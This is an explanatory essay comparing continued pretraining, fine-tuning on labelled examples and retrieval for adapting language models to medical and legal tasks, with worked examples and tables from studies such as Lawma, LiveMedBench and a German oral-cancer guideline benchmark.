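### Style improves before facts do

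In the November 2026 study, Doll and colleagues trained eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on the same German corpus and tested each at 18 points to track what it learned during training. They measured factual knowledge with multiple-choice exams. To evaluate open-ended answers, they used 216 medical prompts and had another language model, GPT-5-mini, judge whether the adapted model or its original gave the better response.

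To compare how quickly the two kinds of improvement came, they fitted a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, and calculated how many tokens of training a model needed to reach 90% of its total gain. The median was 1.7 billion tokens for the judge's preferences and 3.5 billion for exam accuracy. If both follow a simple exponential curve with those medians, a developer who stopped at 1.7 billion tokens would get 90% of the available gain in judged quality but about two thirds of the gain in exam accuracy.

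The likely reason is that the models learned the style of medical German before its facts. Scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped improving early, while factuality scores rose until the end of training and closely followed the exam results. The change in how often the model used each token, which was measured without a judge, levelled off at 1.9 billion tokens. This order makes sense because the loss function rewards a field's common wording at least as much as its rare facts.

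The difference in speed is not firmly established. Only six models had curves that allowed the comparison, and five of them showed the pattern (*p* = 0.06). No medical experts checked the answers. The risk is still serious for anyone who evaluates a model by reading its replies, because a briefly trained model may sound more expert than its error rate justifies. Doll and colleagues conclude that continued pretraining alone is unlikely to be the most effective method where factual precision matters most, and they suggest combining it with retrieval.

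### Medical models against the strongest general ones

A hospital may care more about which available model gives the best advice than about these matched comparisons. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models zero-shot on 2,756 real cases from online medical communities. An automatic grader checked each reply against criteria drawn from a physician's answer and deducted points for harmful or false statements. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first with 39.2% of the available points. The best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%, and Google's MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%.

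Yan and colleagues overstate their results when they write that general models "consistently outperform" medical ones. The medical model Baichuan M3 beat most of the general models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 18.3%. They attribute the general models' lead to scale, and GPT-5.2 is probably much larger than MedGemma. Scale can't fully explain the lead, though, because the general model Qwen3-14B scored 15.4% with about half as many parameters as MedGemma. The models also differ in age and later training, so the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of medical text. In *HIVMedQA*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2025) found similarly mixed results on questions about HIV care. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on most measures, but the three medical models did not always beat the general ones, and larger models were not reliably better.

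In LiveMedBench, Yan and colleagues took the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of several leading models and had GPT-4.1 classify the causes of the errors. Gaps in knowledge and hallucinations each accounted for at most about 8%. Between 35% and 48% were failures to fit the advice to the patient, for example by ignoring another illness or a reason not to give a drug. If that classification is roughly right, most of the serious errors that remain in strong models are ones that further training on medical text would not obviously correct. They resemble the error of quoting all three apixaban criteria and then misapplying them to a 79-year-old.

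### Hospital records

The case for domain pretraining is strongest for text that general models could not have read. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens of patient notes from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, and 627 billion tokens from the internet. Like BloombergGPT, Lang1 was trained from scratch. They tested how well it could use a patient's notes to predict events such as death in hospital, readmission within 30 days or an insurer's refusal to pay.

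The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted a higher risk than one who was not. Guessing gives 50%, and the shortfall from 100% is the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order.

Training on the notes did not help when models were prompted zero-shot. Both general and specialised models did poorly on four of the five tasks, with scores from 36.6% to 71.7%. Lang1's accuracy on reading comprehension rose during pretraining, but its zero-shot predictions stayed near or below chance. Jiang and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word in a note does not teach a model how notes relate to later outcomes.

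After fine-tuning on past cases, however, the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 beat the best zero-shot score on every task, by 1.7 points for deaths to 23.7 points for insurance denials, even though the general models included one with 671 billion parameters. Most of the 23.7-point lead cannot be credited to the hospital notes, since only Lang1 had seen labelled examples. When the researchers also fine-tuned two general models, of 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, Lang1 led by 3.6 to 6.8 points. This is a better estimate of what the notes contributed, although the models differed in other respects and the 70-billion-parameter one received a less computationally demanding form of fine-tuning.

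The advantage also held on records from outside the hospital that supplied the notes. On readmissions in MIMIC-III, a set of Boston records, Lang1 scored 66.4% after fine-tuning on New York cases, compared with 60.8% for Llama 3.2 1B, a general model of the same size.

*Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) tests continued pretraining more directly. Its model starts from a general one and is trained further on health records, then trained to predict outcomes such as death and readmission. Leaving out the training on records lowered AUROC on all four tasks. The general model's original pretraining also mattered. When the researchers replaced the plain-language descriptions of medical events with code tokens, the score for predicting deaths in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.772.

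The type of text may explain why training on patient notes helped here, while training on papers did little for the models in Jeong and colleagues' study. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) had already found that models trained on clinical notes beat general models that used a similar amount of computing. PubMedGPT, which was trained on biomedical papers and used the most training computation of the models compared, did not beat much smaller models trained on notes. Notes are full of abbreviations, fragments and grammatical errors that rarely appear in journals, and privacy rules keep most notes off the web.

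## Fine-tuning on labelled examples of the task

Lang1 improved most when Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned it on data from past patients whose outcomes they knew. Plain domain text lacks this kind of information. For example, unlabelled court opinions show how judges write, but not which label researchers want for each opinion. Models fine-tuned on labelled examples often beat much larger general models by wide margins, though nearly all the evidence comes from tasks where the model picks a label or extracts text.

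### What the labels teach

In the simplest case, the model learns to output a single token, such as "A" for yes. Continued pretraining computes the loss on every token, but in fine-tuning developers usually compute it only on the output, so every example adjusts the weights for that one decision. This is one reason a few hundred labelled examples can be enough.

The examples show the model how the researchers define each label, which may differ from ordinary legal usage. For example, a database of US Supreme Court decisions records whether each decision altered one of the Court's own precedents. *Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) turns the database's rule for coding this into a prompt. The answer is yes if the opinion effectively says that the decision overruled a precedent, or if the majority states that a precedent has been "disapproved" or is "no longer good law". The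 answer is no if the Court merely "distinguishes" the precedent, meaning it finds that the precedent does not apply to the present case.

Suppose a majority distinguishes an old precedent so narrowly that it will hardly ever apply again, and a dissenting judge says the Court has effectively overruled it. A general model might follow the argument, agree with the dissent and answer that the precedent was overruled, as some law professors would. Under the codebook it was not overruled, so the model has made an error without misunderstanding the law.

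Adding the rule to the prompt would probably correct that error. But the rule does not mention precedents that later decisions have "overtaken", so a model given only the rule would have to guess how to label an opinion in which the majority uses that wording. If the coders had labelled twenty such opinions "no", a model fine-tuned on their labels could learn the convention.

Labelled examples also show how common each label is. For *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023), four law students labelled 2,748 paragraphs from Supreme Court opinions as "formal" reasoning, "grand" reasoning or neither. Formal reasoning applies the law as a closed system of rules, while grand reasoning also weighs social and political consequences. The students needed weeks of practice to label consistently. About 32% of the paragraphs contained formal or grand reasoning.

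Working from a written description, GPT-4 found 89% of the paragraphs that contained formal or grand reasoning. Only 43% of the paragraphs it flagged were relevant, which implies that it flagged about two thirds of all paragraphs. LEGAL-BERT, a small model pretrained on legal text and then fine-tuned on the students' labels, found 81% of the relevant paragraphs, and 73% of those it flagged were relevant. It therefore flagged about 36% of all paragraphs, close to the true share. A version of BERT without the legal pretraining did almost as well, which suggests that fine-tuning on the labels mattered more than pretraining on legal text. GPT-4 did poorly on the harder task of telling formal from grand reasoning, even with the students' codebook.

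The output format is the easiest of these things to learn, but a general model can still make many errors by not following it. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on sorting posts into four categories, and 15.1% of its replies matched none of them and counted as errors. Fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers cannot make this error because they can only output one of the permitted labels.

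### Lawma

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues provide the most extensive comparison in law. They built 260 classification tasks from the Supreme Court database and a similar database for the US Courts of Appeals. Some tasks are simple, such as naming the area of law, while others require judging whether a decision was liberal or conservative. They matched the databases to the text of 24,916 cases and reserved a fifth of the cases for testing, so no model was fine-tuned on an opinion it later had to label. They also removed some examples of the most common labels. A program that always chose the most common label would have been right 40% of the time.

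They then fine-tuned five small open models on all 260 tasks at once and called the resulting models Lawma. The table compares Lawma's error rates with those of general models.

| Model | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, not fine-tuned | 41% |
| Llama 3 405B | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% |
| Lawma 135M | 23% |
| Lawma 360M | 18% |
| Lawma 1B | 15% |
| Lawma 3B | 14% |
| Lawma 8B | 13% |

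Lawma 8B was right 87% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model tested. GPT-4.5 was one or two percentage points behind Claude. The smallest Lawma model, with 135 million parameters, roughly matched both. Larger models gained more from fine-tuning, but the 8-billion-parameter model made only two fewer errors per hundred than the 1-billion-parameter model.

Lawma 8B is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the results allow both a matched comparison with the base model and a system comparison with Claude. Fine-tuning cut the base model's error rate by 28 percentage points. The base model's error rate had been 19 points higher than Claude's, so Lawma's is nine points lower.

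The researchers also tested SaulLM 54B, a model adapted to law more generally through continued pretraining and instruction tuning on legal text. It got 47% of the answers right, four points more than its base model. The gains of 28 and four points are not strictly comparable because the base models differ, but the difference is large.

Lawma 8B's lead varied widely between tasks. Of ten tasks of particular interest to legal scholars, it beat Claude on seven and matched it on three. It led by 30 points on identifying the ideological direction of the lower court's decision, where Claude did no better than always choosing the most common label. The researchers did not tune the prompts for any model, so better prompts might have helped the general models. The general models also date from early 2025 or earlier, so the nine-point lead is weak evidence of how Lawma 8B would compare with the best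 models available in late 2026.

### How many examples are enough

For the same ten tasks, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on 10 to 1,000 examples, repeating each run with five random selections of examples. A few hundred examples were enough to match or beat Claude on seven of the ten tasks, and accuracy was still rising with the largest training sets. The estimates of how many examples are needed to match Claude are imprecise because the researchers tested Claude on only 100 examples per task, which gives a standard error of about four points at an accuracy of 78%.

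Other learning curves show that the number of labelled examples needed depends on how much the general model already gets right. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) compared GPT-4 prompted zero-shot with small models fine-tuned on a few labelled examples. The fine-tuned models had no advantage in judging sentiment, did about as well as GPT-4 in recognising what a user wanted, and gained more than 5% on two other tasks. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) compared a fine-tuned model with an off-the-shelf filter built to find personal data in text, rather than with a general model. The fine-tuned model did better than the filter after 100 examples in French, German and Spanish, but needed about 500 to 1,000 in some English tests.

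With very few examples, the result of fine-tuning also depends on chance. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on small sets is unstable, so a single successful run with 50 labels is weak evidence.

### Has the gap narrowed?

*Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compares fine-tuned BERT-type models with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus in four studies. The models had to identify the tone of economic news, positions on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court, emotions in German political texts, and nationalist parties' positions on European integration. The fine-tuned models did better in all four, especially on the more specialised tasks. Bucher and Martini argue that prompting works well only if the general model was trained on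 enough examples of a similar task.

Newer general models have caught up with fine-tuned models on some tasks. In *NEPSEE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 received the annotators' instructions and sorted Nepali sentences into three sentiment classes. It scored 0.019 higher than the fine-tuned model NepBERTa on a scale from 0 to 1, but the confidence interval for the difference was −0.015 to 0.051, so the two models effectively tied.

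Huynh and Pham found a similarly small gap on Reddit posts about mental health. They measured F1, which combines the share of anxiety posts that a model finds with the share of its "anxiety" labels that are correct. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846 zero-shot, ahead of a fine-tuned BERT-type model at 0.831 and a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model at 0.812. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.806. An earlier study by Kermani and colleagues tested a single 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.86 with fine-tuning and 0.74 without it.

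The labels in this dataset came from the forum where each post appeared, and 69.3% of the posts from the anxiety forum contained the word "anxiety" or a variant. Huynh and Pham therefore deleted such words and repeated the test. The fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model fell to 0.559, while GPT-5.6 Luna fell only to 0.720 and overtook every fine-tuned model. They did not run Claude on the altered posts. The small model had apparently learned during fine-tuning to rely on these words, which worked on the original test but would fail for people who had not yet named their condition.

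*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) is the broadest test with recent models. It compares the methods from 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each permitted answer, on the papers' 46 English test sets. Jev received the label definitions but no examples. It matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets.

Most of those wins were against published methods that had not been trained on the paper's labels. Jev matched all eight of these, but only 4 of the 38 that had been. Three models from other vendors showed much the same pattern. Šuppa and Kopčan chose many of the papers because they looked difficult, so 12 in 46 should not be taken as a typical rate. They also did not test the vendors' largest general models. Still, the results suggest that the gap has closed mainly on tasks where a label's name is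 enough to show how to apply it.

Šuppa and Kopčan attributed the remaining gap mainly to unstated conventions on 18 of the 34 test sets where Jev fell short. In a set of hateful posts, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that praised hate groups or the supremacy of the author's own group. Jev took the label literally and applied it to 85 posts, while the annotators applied it to 150.

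When the researchers added sentences stating such conventions to Jev's questions, its score rose by an average of 2.5 points. This supports the explanation, but a full search for better questions using labelled data raised the score by 14.4 points, so the rest of that gain must come from other things learned from the labels. A language model drafted the list of causes and one of the researchers then checked it, so the figure of 18 is only a rough guide.

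The same experiment measures the benefit of labels separately from the benefit of changing a model's weights. On 13 tasks where Jev trailed the published method, Šuppa and Kopčan used 500 training labels, plus a further set for choosing between versions, and measured how much of the gap each approach closed.

| Use of the labels | Median share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| Adjusting Jev's probabilities | 23% |
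| Searching for better questions for Jev | 72% |
| Fine-tuning a BERT-type model | 59% |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA | 97% |

The search for better questions did about as well as fine-tuning a small model, without changing Jev's weights and at a median cost of $1.66. Much of the advantage in this literature may therefore come from the labels themselves rather than from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a larger open model still gave the best results and took about an hour on one high-end chip.

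### Two further tests from 2026

*Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its fine-tuned model beat general and legal models in every category of a twelve-task test. The tasks include classifying disputes, extracting claims, predicting compensation and reciting articles of the law word for word.

This is weaker evidence of a general advantage than Lawma. The recitation task, which has 3,165 items, is scored only by overlap with the official text, so it rewards memorising the exact wording of articles that a lawyer would look up. Another language model graded five of the other tasks, including the analysis of whole cases. The same team built the model, its training data and the test, so the training examples probably match the test's format more closely than any general model's training would.

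*A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) studies when a system that answers from documents should answer a question and when it should first ask the user to clarify. A user who has just heard about two credit cards, for example, might ask about the rewards of "this credit card", and the system should then ask which one. If the conversation has mentioned only one card the user could plausibly mean, the system should answer.

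A model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 3,509 examples, made the right decision on 96.6% of 383 other examples. The same model without fine-tuning was right 64.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 79.4% for the older GPT-4o.

GPT-5.6 Sol caught slightly more of the ambiguous questions than the fine-tuned model did, 93.3% against 91.3%. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 103 errors, 96 were unnecessary requests for clarification. It was right on only 48.1% of the questions that looked ambiguous but that the conversation resolved. An unnecessary question and a confident answer about the wrong credit card count equally as errors in the accuracy figure.

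The training examples set this threshold. He and colleagues removed the questions that only looked ambiguous from the training data and fine-tuned a similar small model on the rest. Its accuracy on such questions fell from 87.3% to 35.4%, while its accuracy on truly ambiguous ones rose from 84.6% to 97.1%. Without those examples, the small model asked for clarification too often, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

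The advantage also carried over to new subjects. On conversations about banking and telecommunications, which were absent from the training data, the similar small model was right 92.6% and 90.2% of the time, while the best general models scored 70.4% and 71.9%. However, the researchers created the new test questions by the same procedure as the old ones, using the same rule for deciding what counts as ambiguous.

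### When the labelling rule changes

Fine-tuned models do less well when the test tasks define their labels differently from the training tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on the Courts of Appeals tasks and tested it on the Supreme Court ones, which cover similar concepts but define many of them differently. Accuracy rose by up to 18.8 points early in training, then fell to 51.6%, which was 11.3 points above the starting level. Lawma 8B, which was trained on both sets of tasks, reached 82.4%.

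Fine-tuning on related labels can make an already strong model worse. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, trained models to grade written answers from 1 to 5 in English, Spanish and Basque. The training data came from OpenAI's GPT models. One test, RECON, was made the same way, with GPT-4o writing answers meant to deserve each score. The other, FLASK, used scores from human graders. For English, the table gives the correlation between the models' scores and the reference scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 8B and 70B models are versions of Latxa, a Llama model adapted to Basque.

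| Model | RECON (similar to training data) | FLASK (human scores) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, zero-shot | 0.526 | 0.301 |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 0.841 | 0.393 |
| 70B, zero-shot | 0.803 | 0.594 |
| 70B, fine-tuned | 0.900 | 0.440 |
| GPT-5.2, zero-shot | 0.844 | 0.684 |

On RECON, fine-tuning raised the 8B model to the level of GPT-5.2. On FLASK, it helped the 8B model a little but made the 70B model clearly worse, and GPT-5.2 did much better than both. The 70B model also got worse in Spanish and Basque. Zubiaga and colleagues elsewhere report 0.524 for what appears to be the same untuned 70B model in English, so the drop in English may be smaller than it looks in the table.

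The 70B model gave more top scores after each pass through the training data. Its agreement with the human graders fell most clearly on logic and factual accuracy, and improved slightly on conciseness and readability. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that the small model graded too poorly at the start to get much worse, while the large model graded well until fine-tuning taught it to score too high. They fine-tuned only one 70B model for this comparison, so the model size at which fine-tuning stops helping and starts to hurt is unknown. A team that fine-tunes a model on one hospital's coding rules should still retest it before using it with another hospital's rules.

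### Disagreement with a codebook

In most of these studies, an error is a model label that differs from the dataset's label, which may itself be doubtful. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) treats the codebook as part of the measuring instrument and warns that reference labels can contain mistakes or follow conventions that nobody could work out from the written rules. In the clarification study, two of the researchers independently labelled 80 questions and disagreed on four, all of them among the 20 that only looked ambiguous.

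The Courts of Appeals database records how often two coders agreed, which helps to show how many of Lawma's remaining errors are real mistakes rather than the result of ambiguous labels. Coders agreed on the general area of law in 97.6% of cases, and Lawma 8B matched the database in 93.2%. On one of the variables for ideological direction, coders agreed in 94% of cases and Lawma matched the database in 80.5%, so ambiguous labels cannot explain most of the model's errors there. On a variable about the weight of the evidence, coders agreed in only 76% of cases and Lawma matched the database in 78.7%. A model that matches the labels about as often as a second coder does has little measurable room to improve, even if some of the labels are wrong.

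High agreement also does not show that a model applies the written rules. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, Zixian He (2026) gave four open models increasingly detailed instructions for coding political events, without fine-tuning them. Their average F1 rose from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.633 with full definitions, examples and rules for hard cases. But reversing only the order of the codebook's entries changed 21.2% of the answers in a sample of 312.

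If a scholar wants 20,000 opinions coded exactly as an existing database would code them, agreement with the database is the right measure, and fine-tuning on a few hundred labels is probably worthwhile. A doctor who asks an open question wants a true and complete answer, and there may be no fixed set of labels for a model to learn.

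## Retrieving domain documents at answer time

Retrieval does not require labelled examples, so developers can use it for open questions as long as some document contains the answer. In matched comparisons, it has removed most of the hallucinations from some models' answers but made other models less accurate. Its effect depends heavily on how often the search finds the right passage and how often the model would have been right without retrieval.

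### From a document to an answer

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings of its retrieval system, which makes the system a useful example. The document store held only the 156-page German guideline on cancer of the oral cavity.

The system first splits the document into passages, or chunks, of about 400 tokens. Neighbouring chunks share 64 tokens so that a sentence at the boundary usually appears whole in one of them. The split can still break up a longer stretch of text. If it separates the three criteria on the apixaban label from the statement that any two are enough, a model that receives only the list may answer that a patient has to meet all three.

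An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and ranks the chunks by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the question's. This method can retrieve a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't contain the answer. For example, the label's passages on atrial fibrillation and on blood clots share most of their vocabulary. The search can also return passages on the wrong topic. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a user asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and a small model used them in its answer.

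The system runs a keyword search alongside the vector search. It uses BM25, a standard formula that scores each chunk by which of the question's words it contains and gives rare words more weight. BM25 is good at finding a drug name or a recommendation number, but it will miss the relevant chunk if the user writes "kidney test" and the document has only "serum creatinine".

The system merges the two rankings with a simple rule:

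score = 1/(60 + rank in vector search) + 1/(60 + rank in keyword search).

A chunk that ranks third in both searches scores 0.0317, slightly more than a chunk that ranks first in one and tenth in the other (0.0307). The rule favors chunks that both searches find, so it can push down a chunk that only one search found.

Next, a reranking model processes the question together with each of the top 20 chunks and reorders the chunks. This is slower than comparing vectors but usually more precise. The system keeps the best five and inserts them into the prompt. The right chunk is lost if it ranks below the top 20 before reranking or below the top five after it. Keeping more chunks would reduce that risk but add more irrelevant text. When Kim and colleagues increased the number of passages from 1 to 16, the passages covered only gradually more of the necessary information, and a smaller proportion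 of them were relevant.

Finally, the model can still misuse an accurate passage when it writes the answer. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The study it cited used that dose but did not examine whether it was the safest.

A retrieval system can fetch solved examples instead of documents. Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, found that prompting with retrieved examples beat zero-shot prompting at detecting errors in clinical notes for all nine models they tested. Using solved examples is closer to learning from labels than to looking up facts, so the rest of this section is about documents.

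### When retrieval lowers the error rate

A short calculation shows how good the search has to be. Let *e*₀ be the model's closed-book error rate, *e*₁ its error rate when the prompt contains the right passage, and *e*₂ its error rate when the prompt contains only wrong ones. If the search finds the right passage for a share *r* of the questions, the error rate with retrieval is

*r* · *e*₁ + (1 − *r*) · *e*₂.

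Retrieval helps if this is lower than *e*₀. As long as wrong passages lead to more errors than right ones, that happens when

*r* > (*e*₂ − *e*₀) / (*e*₂ − *e*₁).

Suppose a weak model gets 30% of questions wrong closed-book, 8% with the right passage and 40% with a wrong one. Retrieval reduces its errors if the search finds the right passage more than 10/32 of the time, or about 31%, so even a poor search would help. A stronger model might have error rates of 8%, 5% and 15% in the same three conditions. Its threshold is 7/10, or 70%, because the right passage lowers its error rate by only 3 points, while a wrong one raises it by 7.

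The same search program can therefore reduce one model's errors and increase another's. If it finds the right passage 60% of the time, the weak model's error rate falls from 30% to 20.8%, while the strong model's rises from 8% to 9%.

Developers can also lower the threshold by making wrong passages less harmful. If a model ignored every irrelevant passage and answered as it would closed-book, *e*₂ would equal *e*₀ and the threshold would be zero. Telling the model to abstain when the passages lack the answer can bring *e*₂ below *e*₀ if only wrong answers count as errors.

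The formula assumes that the closed-book error rate is the same whether or not the search succeeds. But well-known facts appear in many documents, so they may be both easier to find and more likely to be in the model's weights already. In an extreme case, the strong model would already have an error rate of 5% on the questions where the search succeeds. The right passages would then not lower the error rate, and retrieval could only raise it.

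### One guideline, five models

Vollmer and colleagues tested five general models with and without retrieved passages, under the same system prompt. The search nearly always succeeded. Clinicians wrote the 50 questions based on the oral cancer guideline, covering topics from risk factors to follow-up care. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from another developer, compared each answer with a reference answer taken from the guideline. It rated accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged hallucinations, defined as invented specifics or claims that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge.

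| Model | Accuracy, without → with retrieval | Gain (95% interval) | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 → 4.34 | 0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 → 4.38 | 0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 → 4.34 | 0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 → 4.44 | 0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.18 → 4.48 | 0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28% → 4% |
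| All five | | 0.64 (0.47 to 0.80) | 42% → 4% |

With retrieval, accuracy rose by 0.64 points on average, but the gains for the two strongest models were small enough to be due to chance. The best model's lead over the worst shrank from 0.78 points to 0.14. A hospital that had the guideline in its document store would have gained little accuracy on this test by paying for a stronger model.

Hallucinations fell sharply for every model, including the strong ones. The number of GPT-5 answers with a hallucination dropped from 14 to 2. An answer that is right on the main point still counts as a hallucination if it contains one invented detail, so the two measures can differ.

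Longer answers have more room for such details, and retrieval shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264. Adjusted for length, the accuracy gain was 0.48 points, and the fall in hallucinations was still large.

The search results fit the threshold formula, since the five inserted chunks included 92% of the reference passages, well above the 70% that the strong model in the example needed. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline directly, its accuracy rose from 4.44 with ordinary retrieval to 4.96, with no hallucinations. Missed passages alone probably don't explain that gap. Even if the search had failed on 8% of the questions and every one of those answers had received the lowest score, the average would have been about 4.64. Some of the loss must have come from questions where the right passage was in the prompt, perhaps cut short or surrounded by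 others.

Two smaller tests gave larger gains. On 25 further questions about the same guideline, accuracy rose by 1.11 points and hallucinations fell from 32% to 1%. GPT-5 improved by a statistically significant 0.64 points. DeepSeek improved by 1.24 points this time, as much as Mistral did, but it had started lower on these questions, at 3.68. A strong model's gain therefore seems to depend on whether it already knows the answers to the questions asked. On 20 questions about a second guideline, on jaw necrosis, accuracy rose by 1.07 points and hallucinations fell from 40% to 4%.

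These results probably overstate what a typical user would gain. All the questions came from the document that the system searched, and 17 of the original 50 asked about the strength of a recommendation or its evidence, which a model can hardly know without the guideline. The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* gives a similar warning about its own result, in which retrieval raised Gemini 2.5's accuracy from 52.15% to 65.57%. The researchers knew what kinds of questions the test contained and could choose documents to suit them.

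How much hallucinations fall also depends on the grader. In an earlier round, human reviewers flagged hallucinations in 1.3% of the answers Mistral gave without the guideline, and in 7.3% of those from a custom version of ChatGPT with access to it. Vollmer and colleagues treat the later measurements as replacing these. They also rely more on the automated judge and the search logs than on the human ratings, because the experts could almost always tell which answers had used retrieval.

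### Pooled results

The average benefit across many studies is much smaller. Vollmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, *Improving Large Language Model Applications in Biomedicine with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, McCoy and Wright, 2025), which found a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval (95% interval 1.19 to 1.53).

If the outcome were whether an answer was correct, retrieval would have multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.35. A model that got 30% of questions wrong has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 1.35 gives 3.15, or an error rate of about 24%, with an interval from roughly 22% to 26.5%. An error rate of 10% would fall to about 7.6%. These conversions are only illustrations, because the pooled studies used different tasks and measures.

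By comparison, a fall in hallucinations from 42% to 4% cuts the odds of a hallucination by a factor of about 17. The outcomes differ, but the contrast suggests that conditions are unusually favourable for retrieval when the system uses one well-chosen guideline and the questions are written from it.

Results vary widely between studies, as examples in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* show. Wada and colleagues found that retrieval eliminated hallucinations from a local model's answers about contrast agents, which make tissues visible on scans. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues tested three commercial models on the use of antibiotics to prevent infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. Retrieval left one model's accuracy about the same and lowered the accuracy of the other two.

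A second meta-analysis, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), pooled 19 results from 15 studies on how often systems ranked the correct diagnosis first. Augmented systems did so in 52.5% of cases and models on their own in 35.4%, so their error rates by this measure were 47.5% and 64.6%.

Not all of that difference can be attributed to retrieval, because the augmented group also includes fine-tuned models and agents, which work through a case in several steps and may call other programs. Most of the 19 results also come from different studies with different patients. Accuracy varied more with the choice of test than with augmentation. It averaged 52.0% on one collection of cases and 21.7% on another, where more of the diseases were extremely rare. If the augmented systems were tested on easier cases, that alone would make them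 look more accurate.

Four of the studies tested an augmented system and its baseline on the same cases. The augmented system did better in all four, by 4.5 to 36 percentage points. This is firmer evidence that augmentation of some kind helps, although Nguyen and colleagues rated every result in the analysis at high risk of bias.

### Passages that leave out the answer

The threshold formula depends on what models do when the search fails. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this by sorting questions by whether the passages contained enough information for a definite answer. Under the paper's definition, the answer must be plausible given the passages but need not be true. The old donanemab label would therefore count as sufficient for a question about the starting dose, even though the dose has since changed.

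People labelled 115 deliberately difficult questions in this way. The passages were sufficient for about 55% of them. The table shows the share of questions that models answered correctly, declined to answer and got wrong.

| Model | Sufficient: correct / declined / wrong | Insufficient: correct / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3% | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7% | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4% |
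| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2% | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4% | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6% |

Even with sufficient passages, Gemini and GPT-4o got about one question in seven or eight wrong, so a perfect search would not have eliminated errors. With insufficient passages, Claude's rate of wrong answers rose from 3% to 37%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Models with similar accuracy when the search succeeds can therefore differ greatly in how much their error rates rise when it fails. The insufficient group had only 52 questions, too few for small differences between models to mean much, but this difference is large.

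Adding passages also made models less likely to abstain. Claude declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, since Gemini's 100% comes from questions whose answers change over time, and declining those was reasonable without up-to-date documents. But Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may make models more confident, even when it doesn't answer the question.

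In their results for Mistral 7B on Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, retrieval raised correct answers from 6.6% to 28.8%. Most of that gain corresponded to a drop in abstentions, from 29.8% to 11.8%, so wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%. A user who mainly wanted to avoid false answers would therefore notice little change, even though accuracy rose fourfold.

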